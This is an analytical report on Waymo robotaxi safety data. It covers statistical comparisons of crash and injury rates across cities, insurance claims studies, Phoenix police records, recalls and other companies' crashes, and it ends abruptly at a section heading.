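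Waymo's injury figures through June 2026 show an even stronger result in the opposite direction. If the gaps were equal, Phoenix would have had about 26 of the two cities' 107 injury crashes. It had 52, which would have a probability of less than one in a million under that assumption.

The two results cannot both describe the same underlying advantage unless Waymo's performance relative to humans reversed between the two periods and types of crash. The difference more likely comes from the human benchmark for San Francisco, which covers a wide region in one source and mainly the streets where Waymo drives in the other. A significance test accounts only for random error and assumes the benchmark is correct, so a gap based on the wrong streets can look very certain.

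The gaps in Los Angeles and Phoenix are statistically indistinguishable in both the IIHS data and Waymo's injury figures. The difference between San Francisco and Phoenix is statistically significant for injuries. For crashes that inflate an airbag in any vehicle, San Francisco's gap is wider (84% compared with 77% in Phoenix), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Waymo's larger counts

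By June 2026 Waymo had 183 injury crashes across five cities, nearly three times as many as the IIHS rates are based on. Waymo rounds its published rates to two decimals, but for each city, only one whole number of crashes fits the rate and mileage. The table compares these counts with those expected if all five cities had the same rate.

| | Injury crashes | Expected | 95% interval for the injury rate | Airbag crashes | Expected |
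|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 62.1 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 28 | 27.2 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 55.6 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 26 | 24.3 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 45.3 | 0.66 to 1.12 | 19 | 19.8 |
| Austin | 11 | 14.2 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 5.8 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 2 | 2.5 |

*Rates are per million miles. Airbag crashes are those in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle.*

Each city's share of the airbag crashes almost exactly matches its share of the miles. No city is more than two crashes away from its expected count, so ranking the cities on this measure is meaningless.

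Injury crashes vary more across the cities. Los Angeles had about 13 more than expected and Phoenix 10 fewer, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Phoenix had 52 of the two cities' 110 injury crashes, compared with 64 expected, and a split at least that far from the expected one would occur about 3% of the time if their underlying rates were equal. None of the other nine pairs of cities differs significantly at the 5% level. Phoenix and San Francisco have rates of 0.56 and 0.67, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 44% of the time. Austin has the lowest rate, but its 11 injury crashes are close to the 11.9 expected at Phoenix's rate.

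Austin's first place is also recent. In the edition that ran to March 2026, Waymo gave Phoenix the lowest injury rate, 0.57, and Austin 0.70. Austin had 11 injury crashes by then, and still had 11 three months and 5.3 million miles later. Assuming Waymo did not revise the earlier count, one quarter without an injury crash was enough to move Austin ahead of Phoenix.

When the cities are this close, decisions about individual crashes can also change their order. In October 2024, Waymo began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This change, a revised crash report and one further review added six earlier crashes to the injury count. In one of them, a person fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the Waymo's lane. The impact with the Waymo did not cause the injury, but Waymo counted the crash because human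 crash data would include it. One such decision in Austin would put Phoenix back in first place.

Robotaxis have a lower injury rate than human drivers in all five cities, since the top of each interval is well below the local benchmark. Austin and Atlanta have had no serious injuries, but a count of zero is compatible with an average of up to 3.7. In Austin that would be 0.18 per million miles, about the same as the human benchmark of 0.17, so the zero count doesn't establish that robotaxis there cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers.

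### Picking the best of several cities

Some city will rank first even if the differences are pure chance. Anyone who picks that city because of its rank and then asks whether it is special has already selected for luck.

Cities with small fleets are especially likely to rank first or last. At the average rate in the IIHS data, Austin would have had 0.7 crashes over its 555,000 miles. At that rate, it had a 49% chance of having no crashes and ranking first. With one crash, its rate would have been 1.80 per million miles, higher than in any of the other three cities. Austin was therefore very likely to rank first or last, regardless of how well the cars drove there.

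The same problem affects the one significant difference in Waymo's injury rates, which is between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Five cities make ten pairs. If all five had equally large fleets and the same underlying rate, the chance that at least one pair would differ "significantly" at the 5% level would be nearly 30%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it to 0.5%, and the difference between Phoenix and Los Angeles is far from significant at that level. A single test of whether all five injury rates are equal gives a p-value of 18%, so it doesn't reject a common rate either.

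Waymo's page also gives four measures, which allows 36 comparisons between pairs of cities. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce up to two significant results on average, and there are two. Both compare Phoenix with Los Angeles, and they favor different cities. Phoenix has fewer injury crashes per mile, but all seven of the two cities' crashes that inflated an airbag in the Waymo itself were in Phoenix, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

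The ranking also depends on which edition of the data is used. In Waymo's December 2025 edition, Los Angeles ranked first and Phoenix second of four cities for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Phoenix was last of five in the March 2026 edition and fourth in June. Atlanta ranked first in both later editions, with one such crash in the March edition and two in the June edition.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose the cities from old data and compare them only on new miles. At the end of 2025, Phoenix had the lowest injury rate and Los Angeles the highest. Over the next six months, Phoenix had 12 injury crashes and Los Angeles had 24, where equal rates would have given 16 and 20. Phoenix again had the lower rate of the two, which makes a real difference a little more plausible, but if the rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven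 about 23% of the time. Phoenix no longer had the lowest rate of all the cities on the new miles.

The evidence that Los Angeles was worse than the other cities in the same half-year is also weaker than it looks. Los Angeles had 24 of the 54 injury crashes in the four cities with figures for the whole period, compared with 17 expected from its mileage. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and allowing for the fact that Los Angeles was picked because it stood out would raise that percentage.

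### How many miles would be enough

For two cities with equal mileage, a standard approximation gives the distance needed in each:

miles in each city (millions) = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (rate A + rate B) ÷ (rate A − rate B)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Cities with similar crash rates take many more miles to rank because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed.

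If the true rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles were 1.10 and 1.16 crashes per million miles, as in the IIHS paper, each city would need about 4.9 billion driverless miles to show which is lower. Waymo drove 11.6 million miles in Phoenix between April and June 2026. At that pace, reaching 4.9 billion would take more than a century, and by then the cars would have changed too much for the answer to be useful. The difference also hardly matters to a passenger, since it amounts to one additional crash every 17 million miles. Separating the injury rates of Phoenix and Austin would take a similar distance.

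Ranking Phoenix and San Francisco is more realistic. If their true rates were 1.10 and 1.56, about 100 million miles in each city would be enough to tell them apart. Phoenix had 92 million by June 2026 and San Francisco had 82 million, and at their recent pace both would pass 100 million before the end of the year. Researchers would still have to judge all the additional crashes by the same standard, but companies have not had to report some minor crashes since June 2025.

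## Insurance claims

Insurance claims do not depend on which crashes the local police record, because people whose cars are hit have good reason to file a claim even if no officer came. Claims also show who has to pay for a crash, whereas a crash rate includes every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault.

Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, have published two studies based on insurance claims. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) covered 3.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Their follow-up, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin.

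### What a liability claim records

Third-party liability insurance pays for harm that a policyholder causes to others. Property damage liability covers other people's vehicles and belongings, and bodily injury liability covers their medical and related costs. After a crash, a claims adjuster assigns each side a percentage of the responsibility. Di Lillo and colleagues counted a claim if it had led, or would probably lead, to a payment, even if the policyholder was only partly responsible. They note that this is not the same as legal fault. One crash can produce both types of claim, so adding the two overstates the number of crashes.

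If another driver runs a red light and injures the passengers in a Waymo, the claim goes to that driver's insurer. A low rate of claims against Waymo therefore shows that its cars rarely harm other people, but it is a much weaker measure of the risk to its passengers.

Insurance adjusters can hear from both sides of a crash, whereas companies write the federal crash reports themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* illustrates how much this can matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' narratives classified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only seven of them, although it was instructed to use only the geometry of the crash.

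Claims data may also be biased in Waymo's favor. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, which should help the company refute weak claims, while many human drivers have only their own account of a crash. An insurer might therefore pay a claim against a human driver that video would have refuted. This could make Waymo's claim rate lower than that of human drivers even if its cars crashed just as often.

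Claims also arrive late, because people may take months to file and insurers take time to settle. The 2023 study stopped counting both miles and reported claims on August 1, 2023, so crashes from that July had hardly any time to produce a claim. Di Lillo and colleagues reviewed known crashes for likely claims and argued that unexpected late claims are rarer for Waymo because its cars detect collisions promptly. Prompt detection helps establish that a crash happened, but not whether someone will later report neck pain.

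### From insured cars to a human benchmark

Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long, but usually not how far people drive them. For the 2023 study, Di Lillo and colleagues took claims from 2016 to 2021 and selected private vehicles registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated. They then converted years of insurance into miles:

human claim rate = claims ÷ (insured vehicle-years × average miles per vehicle per year)

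The claim rate depends heavily on the assumed mileage. If 100 cars produce four claims a year and each drives 12,000 miles, the rate is 3.3 claims per million miles. If each drives 10,000 miles, it is 4.0. Di Lillo and colleagues used state average mileages, which were higher than the urban averages and so gave a lower human benchmark. They then combined the Phoenix and San Francisco rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage in each city.

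The 2023 benchmark drew on more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, and the 2024 benchmark on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, so chance errors in the human rates are negligible. However, the benchmark matches location less precisely than Waymo's crash comparisons do, because it assigns claims by where drivers live rather than where they crash. A San Francisco resident's crash in Sacramento, for example, counts toward San Francisco. The benchmark also includes freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile and which Waymo mostly avoided. Including them probably makes human drivers look safer relative to Waymo than they would on comparable roads.

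### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the 2024 results. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with roughly 75 and 25 expected at the human benchmark.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo claims | 9 | 2 |
| Waymo claims per million miles | 0.36 | 0.08 |
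| Reduction compared with all human drivers | 88% (77% to 95%) | 92% (71% to 99%) |
| Reduction compared with drivers of newer cars | 86% (73% to 94%) | 90% (64% to 99%) |

*The 95% intervals in brackets are new calculations from the claim counts, using the exact Poisson method and treating the human benchmark as certain.*

Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance, although the size of the injury reduction is uncertain because it is based on only two claims. The 2023 study, which had even less data, found no injury claims, compared with about four expected for human drivers, and three property damage claims, compared with about 13.

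The second benchmark in the 2024 study covers cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking and similar features. It addresses the objection that Waymo's new cars should not be compared with old ones. Waymo's advantage shrinks by only two percentage points against this benchmark, which implies that the newer cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than average. This is plausible because emergency braking reduces claims for damage to other vehicles by only 14%, even though it halves front-to-rear crashes, according to IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute. People who own newer cars may also drive differently, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the technology.

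The 2023 study also covers Waymo's trained human drivers, who had driven 14.4 million miles in its vehicles with the automation off. They had 34% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark and 45% fewer injury claims, though the injury difference was not statistically significant. Waymo's driverless property damage rate in the 2024 study was 84% below theirs. This comparison is rough because the cities, years and routes differ, but it suggests that drunk and careless drivers in the benchmark do not account for most of the gap between the benchmark and the driverless cars.

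No newer claims study seems to have appeared. Jang's June 2026 paper still relies on the 2024 study, which covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo had driven by the end of that month. The claims evidence therefore doesn't cover the software, streets and cities that Waymo has added since 2024.

### Why claims can fall further than crashes

The crash reduction in the IIHS paper was 68%, compared with 88% and 92% for claims. These results are compatible if robotaxis are responsible for a smaller share of their crashes than human drivers are of theirs:

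ratio of liability rates = ratio of crash rates × (robotaxi's share responsible ÷ human share responsible)

Suppose human drivers have 100 crash involvements over some distance and are responsible in 50 of them, as when every crash involves two cars and one driver at fault. Robotaxis with a crash rate 68% lower would have 32 involvements over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be a main or possible main contributor in 10 of 64 crashes, or 16%. At that share, the robotaxis would be responsible in five of their 32 involvements, so cases of liability would fall by 90%, from 50 to five.

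That is very close to the claims results, though the agreement is partly luck, since not every responsible driver faces a claim. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports the same explanation with data from all robotaxi companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

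Abrupt, unnecessary braking would hardly show up in liability claims. If a robotaxi braked for no reason and the car behind ran into it, the adjuster might well blame the driver behind. A fleet that did this often would have many crashes but few liability claims against it, so only a crash count could reveal the problem. Waymo's cars show no sign of it, since other vehicles rear-ended them less often than they rear-ended human drivers in the IIHS data.

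Waymo (2024) somewhat overstated the Swiss Re study in calling it "robust evidence" that Waymo had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. Jang finds about 5.6 federal crash reports per million miles for Waymo, compared with 0.43 liability claims. Some of that difference is because other drivers were at fault, but many reported collisions are also too minor for anyone to file a claim, whoever caused them.

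### Claims and the ranking of cities

The published reductions are for all the cities combined, with no separate result for Phoenix. Eleven claims are too few for a breakdown by city to show much. If all nine property damage claims had come from two cities with equal mileage, only a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 would differ significantly from an even split, and no split of the two injury claims would be significant.

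A new study would have more claims to analyze. At the 2024 rates, Waymo would have had nearly 100 property damage claims and about 20 injury claims by June 2026, including about 33 property damage claims in Phoenix and 29 in San Francisco. These are about as many as the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS paper. They would still be too few to detect a modest difference between the two robotaxi rates, but a claims benchmark would show whether human drivers cause more damage per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, without relying on police records from either city.

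Insurers have a standard method for handling small samples, called credibility. They combine a group's own record with the average of all groups:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z, between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the group's own record. For the cities, Jang uses Z = miles ÷ (miles + K). K is large if rates fluctuate a lot within each city and small if the cities really differ.

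Jang applied this to 648 federal crash reports about Waymo from June 2025 to April 2026. K was about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. Phoenix's own record got a weight of 0.46, San Francisco's 0.39, Los Angeles's 0.32 and Austin's 0.12. The weighting raised Phoenix's rate from 2.9 reports per million miles to an estimated 4.4, while the estimates for the other three cities were all about 6.1.

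Phoenix still ranks first, but an assumption about mileage explains much of its lead. Jang lacked mileage by city for those months and split the total according to each city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. That gives Phoenix 40%, because Waymo started there years earlier. In the first half of 2026, about 26% of the miles in these four cities were in Phoenix. With the shares from that half-year, Phoenix would have 4.5 reports per million miles and Los Angeles 5.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

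### What insurers still want

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write 48% of US car insurance, does not think the available data are enough to set prices. Its position on July 7, 2026, about two weeks before IIHS announced its paper, was that insurers still need "credible claims data" on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

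Insurers have traditionally relied on a driver's record of crashes and traffic offenses, which a driverless car does not have. *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation by APCIA, another insurers' association, described the change as assessing the risk "of systems rather than drivers."

NAMIC is right that 11 claims are few for measuring claim frequency. A traditional actuarial rule gives a group's own record full weight only after 1,082 claims, the number at which a Poisson count has a 90% chance of being within 5% of its average. At its 2024 claim rate, Waymo would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles to reach that number. But an insurer doesn't need that much precision to justify a discount, since even the smallest reduction in the interval for property damage is 77%.

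The lack of data on the cost of claims is a bigger obstacle. An insurer's expected cost per mile is the number of claims per mile multiplied by the average cost of a claim, and the Swiss Re studies compare only the number of claims. If Waymo had 88% fewer claims per mile but each cost three times as much, the expected cost would fall by 64% instead of 88%. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether Waymo's claims are more expensive.

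Adjusters need data from the car to determine what caused a crash. In *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, an analysis for NAMIC, Odom (2025) writes that a typical automated vehicle produces up to four terabytes of data a day and that the law has not settled who owns the data or who may see them. NAMIC's call for better evidence also serves its members' commercial interests, since they would benefit from easier access to the data.

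Liability claims cannot supply the missing data on repair costs, because they cover damage to other people's property, not to the robotaxi and its expensive sensors. Tow records are a poor substitute because even a minor collision can disable a robotaxi. In the federal reports analyzed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, only the robotaxi needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159.

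In InsurTech Magazine (2025), Chris Moore of Apollo ibott, a syndicate at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, called the 90% reduction compared with newer cars "staggering". That figure applies only to injury claims. The reduction in property damage claims is 86%.

Neither IIHS nor Waymo appears to have answered NAMIC directly. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge claims as an alternative to police records, but note that few researchers can get them and that they may cover only a certain time and place. They add that their own results are consistent with the 2024 claims study. This supports the finding that Waymo's cars crash less, but insurers can't set prices from it because police records don't show what a claim costs. Waymo's main evidence on claims is still the Swiss Re study. Updating it with payments and results by city would address much of NAMIC's request and provide the first claims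 data on Phoenix alone.

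## Police files and individual incidents in Phoenix

Phoenix has no published claims data of its own, but police there have files on individual crashes involving Waymo's cars. *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (Focal News, 2026) reports a review of these files that found 88 crashes between September 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them (49%), the Waymo stayed at the scene and the other driver fled, often after causing only minor damage.

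### Drivers who leave

The police records came from Phoenix, Scottsdale, Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, the five cities in Waymo's service area. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in police-reported hit-and-runs 2.4 times as often as human drivers in Maricopa County.

If the analysis used about the same mileage as Teoh and colleagues, 28.2 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.5 hit-and-runs per million miles, and that ratio implies about 0.6 for human drivers. Hit-and-runs would then make up roughly one in seven police-reported crashes for human drivers in Phoenix, compared with one in two for Waymo.

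Waymo praised the rigor of the analysis but argued that nobody can tell whether its cars are in more hit-and-runs or whether the company just reports them to police more consistently than the public does.

The second explanation could account for most of the difference. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Someone who reported every such crash would therefore appear in police files 2.5 times as often as the average driver with the same number of crashes, which is almost exactly the ratio in Phoenix. The close match is partly coincidence, since people may be more likely to call the police when the other driver has fled, and Waymo may not report every scrape.

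Waymo also said that hit-and-runs are uncommon given the more than four million miles its cars drive each week. This doesn't rebut the finding, because the ratio of 2.4 already accounts for mileage. A count of all the hit-and-runs Waymo knows about, reported or not, would be more useful, but the company did not say whether it keeps one.

Safety experts suggested that some drivers leave the scene because they are confused. Missy Cummings pointed out that a robotaxi has no driver to exchange insurance details with. In a 2022 crash in a Chandler parking lot, the driver at fault walked up to the Waymo with her license and registration in hand, found nobody to give them to, and left.

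Waymo offers ways to exchange details, including a QR code on the driver's side door. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* tells other drivers that they don't need to wait for a company representative once they have exchanged information. It also warns that the Waymo may drive on to find a safe place to stop, with a signal on its dome light to show that it has registered the collision. A driver who doesn't know about the signal could easily think the robotaxi has left.

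Sudden braking may also be a factor, though it better explains why someone would hit a Waymo than why they would flee. Police reports obtained by Ray Stern of the Phoenix New Times describe a driverless Waymo that caused a crash in October 2020 by stopping unexpectedly in the middle of the road. The company called the malfunction rare. In another 2020 case, a police officer blamed a Waymo's sudden stop for a rear-end collision, but the officer was the one cited. The rear-end crashes in the IIHS data show no sign that such sudden braking happens often.

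Video could settle some of these cases, but police often did not get it. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes a 2023 crash in Chandler in which a passenger photographed the fleeing car's license plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video, never received it, and let the case go inactive. In Tempe that year, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo with a safety driver. Police requested video twice without success, then suspended their investigation.

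Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before releasing footage, and cites privacy. Cummings suspects that companies are reluctant to release footage because it could reveal "phantom braking", when a car brakes for something that isn't there. But Focal News notes that Cummings presented no evidence for this, and the privacy explanation is plausible too. If the other driver has fled and police have no video, Waymo's account is often the only one available.

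### Why police and federal counts differ

The 88 police-reported crashes are far more than the 31 that Teoh and colleagues used to calculate Waymo's Phoenix crash rate. The table compares the available counts.

| Phoenix-area count | Period | Vehicles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police files | September 2020 to December 2024 | Waymo, including some supervised cars | 88 |
| Federal incidents after cleaning | July 2021 to December 2024 | All companies, including supervised cars | about 136 |
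| Federal incidents judged police-reportable | July 2021 to December 2024 | All companies, including supervised cars | 45 |
| Police-reportable crashes used for the Waymo rate | July 2021 to December 2024 | Waymo, driverless only | 31 |

*The figure of 136 is calculated from the 45 reportable crashes and the 33% of Phoenix incidents that the researchers kept.*

These counts won't necessarily match. The police files begin ten months before the federal data. They also include at least one crash with a safety driver and at least one in a parking lot, a type of location the IIHS researchers excluded. The federal reports cover many contacts too slight for anyone to call the police.

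The "reasonable person" test probably explains much of the remaining difference, because it does not depend on whether Waymo called the police. If a car scratches a Waymo's bumper and drives off, the company may well want a police report for its records, though many private owners would not bother to file one.

The police files still provide a check on the IIHS result. If all 88 crashes had involved driverless cars and had happened over the 28.2 million miles in the IIHS paper, Waymo's rate would be 3.1 per million miles, which is 33% below the human benchmark of 4.63 instead of 76% below it. This is close to a worst case for Waymo, because the count includes crashes from before the study, crashes with supervised cars and crashes that a private owner would not have reported. If the search of the files was reasonably complete, Waymo's cars had fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human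 drivers even on this count. But the size of the Phoenix gap depends heavily on how often the average driver would have called the police.

Police files would not help much in ranking the cities, even if someone also searched them in cities other than Phoenix. San Francisco officers are supposed to document every autonomous vehicle crash, so the same minor collision could produce a police report there but not in Phoenix.

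### Faults that the whole fleet shares

At least three of Waymo's first six recalls followed incidents in Phoenix. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which Waymo can install itself because it owns the cars. The company must then file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. These reports are Waymo's own accounts, but they give much more detail about causes than the crash data.

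On December 11, 2023, two Waymos hit the same pickup truck, but nobody was hurt. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo struck the pickup from behind at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's federal filing. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup two minutes later, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the other filing.

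Both cars had the same software error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that was not in line behind the vehicle towing it. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by January 12, 2024. The company decided to file a recall only in February, after several discussions with NHTSA.

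These collisions add at most two involvements to a crash rate. The rate doesn't show that they had a single cause, or that every other car in the fleet could have made the same error in that situation. Its confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, which these two were not.

The next recall followed a single crash. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision of this kind could occur if four conditions were met:

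- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score."
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and added the missing road edges to the map. All 672 affected cars had both updates by June 6, about two weeks after the crash. The collision was minor and would not appear in Waymo's comparisons of injury or airbag crashes. But hitting a large stationary object is a basic driving error, and before the updates the car might have hit another pole in a different alley.

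Human drivers make mistakes like this too, but correcting one driver doesn't change how the others drive. A fault in Waymo's software, or a repair to it, can affect hundreds or thousands of cars at once. This makes it especially important to find out why a robotaxi crashed, even if the crash was trivial.

### Closed freeways

The 2026 recall concerned a more dangerous failure and was harder to fix. On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more Waymos did the same in Phoenix on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the incidents the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company introduced measures to improve how the cars recognized and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

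Despite these measures, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on May 18. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and, on June 8, decided to issue a recall.

The recall covered 3,871 cars. Between June 16 and June 29, Waymo updated the cars' software to better recognize construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed how it identifies planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, before it had finished updating the fleet.

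The changes did not fully solve the problem. In November, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after more construction-zone incidents, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

NHTSA's recall report mentions no collision in any of the 13 incidents in April and May. The incidents would therefore not have affected a crash rate, even though people work in the highway construction zones and the cars could enter them "at speed." The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported that one rider thought they would die and that Waymo offered three free rides.

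Rare situations like those behind these recalls were likely to occur first in Phoenix, which accounted for more than half of Waymo's driverless miles in the IIHS data. The Bay Area incidents also show that the weakness was not specific to Phoenix. The recalls therefore don't show that Waymo drives worse in Phoenix than elsewhere.

### Serious crashes with little to fix

In some of the worst crashes involving Waymos in the Phoenix area, the robotaxi was not obviously at fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Another vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Waymo said its car had been turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, and that the second impact came less than a second after the first (quoted in Boing Boing, 2025).

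In June 2026, an SUV traveling at high speed in Scottsdale crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light. According to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries. Waymo had to report the crash for that reason, even though its car was stopped.

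On November 16, 2026, a speeding car struck one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix. The impact pushed it into the other Waymo, according to Waymo's statement in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Three people went to the hospital. One had life-threatening injuries, Wong reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026), and local television identified that person as the driver of the speeding car. Police were still investigating but said speed may have contributed.

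Waymo counted only one crash with a serious injury or a death in Phoenix through June 2026, almost certainly the fatal one in Tempe. If so, the count leaves out the Scottsdale crash, and including it would double Phoenix's rate of such crashes. Police may have recorded a less serious injury in Scottsdale, or Waymo may not yet have received their report.

The Van Buren crash could have an even larger effect because it involved two Waymos. If police classify the driver's injury as incapacitating, the crash would count twice and raise Phoenix's total from one to three. Human drivers would have been in about 11 such crashes by late November at Waymo's recent mileage, so Waymo's advantage would shrink from about 90% fewer crashes to roughly 73% fewer, even with no other serious crashes. Nothing published so far suggests that either Waymo could have avoided the collision.

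The severity of a crash is therefore a poor guide to how much the crash shows about a robotaxi's driving. The utility pole collision hurt nobody but led to changes across the whole fleet, while the Van Buren crash, which put three people in the hospital, may not lead to any.

### Failures without a collision

Robotaxi rides have also gone badly wrong without a collision on ordinary Phoenix streets, as they did in the construction zones. In June 2024, police stopped a Waymo that had run a red light and briefly entered an oncoming lane. Waymo told journalists that the car had met "inconsistent construction signage" and could not safely return to its lane, according to Hoodline (2026). Hoodline also describes an incident on the city's light-rail tracks, which the transit agency said ended quickly and caused no major delays.

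On November 20, 2026, a driverless Waymo crossed police tape into a closed intersection near 17th Avenue and Glendale Avenue, where police were investigating a crash, according to Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). Remote staff had to guide the car out, according to Christiansen's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (2026).

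A car in an oncoming lane could easily have hit someone, so a near miss there is a warning about future crashes. Driving through police tape may endanger officers and disrupt their work even if a collision is unlikely. SFist (2026), summarizing a CNN investigation, described driverless cars as creating new problems for city agencies and emergency responders, despite Waymo's data showing far fewer serious injury crashes.

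Waiting for crashes is a bad way to discover dangerous driving behavior, even though the behavior will eventually show up in the crash rate if the cars drive far enough. Thirteen cars entered freeway construction zones before the recall, and a crash count would not have revealed the problem. Some harms, such as a frightened passenger or a blocked emergency vehicle, would never appear in a crash count.

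Individual cases cannot show how common these failures are. Human drivers also run red lights and ignore closure signs, usually without anyone recording it, so there is no human benchmark. The known robotaxi cases are not a random sample, because they come from police calls, passengers' videos, news reports and the incidents that Waymo discloses. A city with more cameras and more press interest could seem to have worse robotaxis. To compare such failures in Phoenix and other cities, researchers would need companies to report them by the same rules everywhere, along with the miles driven on the kinds of roads where they can happen.

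## Other companies, freeways and newer cities

The published crash rates cover only Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, although Archer's headline is about robotaxis in general. Other companies' driverless cars have crashed far more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and the rates for both cities exclude those crashes.

### Crashes without miles

Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered police-reportable. They compared the types of these crashes with Waymo's but could not calculate a crash rate because they did not have Cruise's mileage.

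| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable driverless crashes | 41 | 64 |
| In San Francisco | 32 | 25 |
| In Phoenix | 1 | 31 |
| On roads with limits of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| Rear-end | 17% | 30% |
| T-bone | 29% | 17% |
| Backing up | 12% | 2% |
| Robotaxi a main or possible main contributor | 22% | 16% |

The percentages don't show which company's cars were safer. Cruise's larger share of T-bone crashes could mean that it had many of them per mile or few crashes of other types. The difference in responsibility, nine of 41 crashes compared with 10 of 64, could easily be due to chance.

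Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these data whether its cars crashed more or less often than people. Given its number of driverless crashes, Cruise would have needed 13.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco to match the human crash rate in the IIHS paper, or 5.5 million to match the higher rate for San Francisco County. Waymo's cars drove 2.5 million miles there in 2022 and 2023, when all of Cruise's driverless crashes happened.

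The missing miles also affect the ranking of cities. Adding Cruise to the IIHS data would raise San Francisco's robotaxi crash rate unless Cruise's cars drove more than 20 million miles there, about eight times as far as Waymo's did in those two years, which is very unlikely. Phoenix would therefore probably have been further ahead of San Francisco in a ranking of all robotaxis than in a ranking of Waymo's alone.

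Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. Every robotaxi crash count relies on companies' own reports, so incomplete reporting can make any of these counts less accurate.

In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, in the Phoenix area. None of these rates include that death, which occurred three years before federal crash reporting began.

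### Cars with a supervisor

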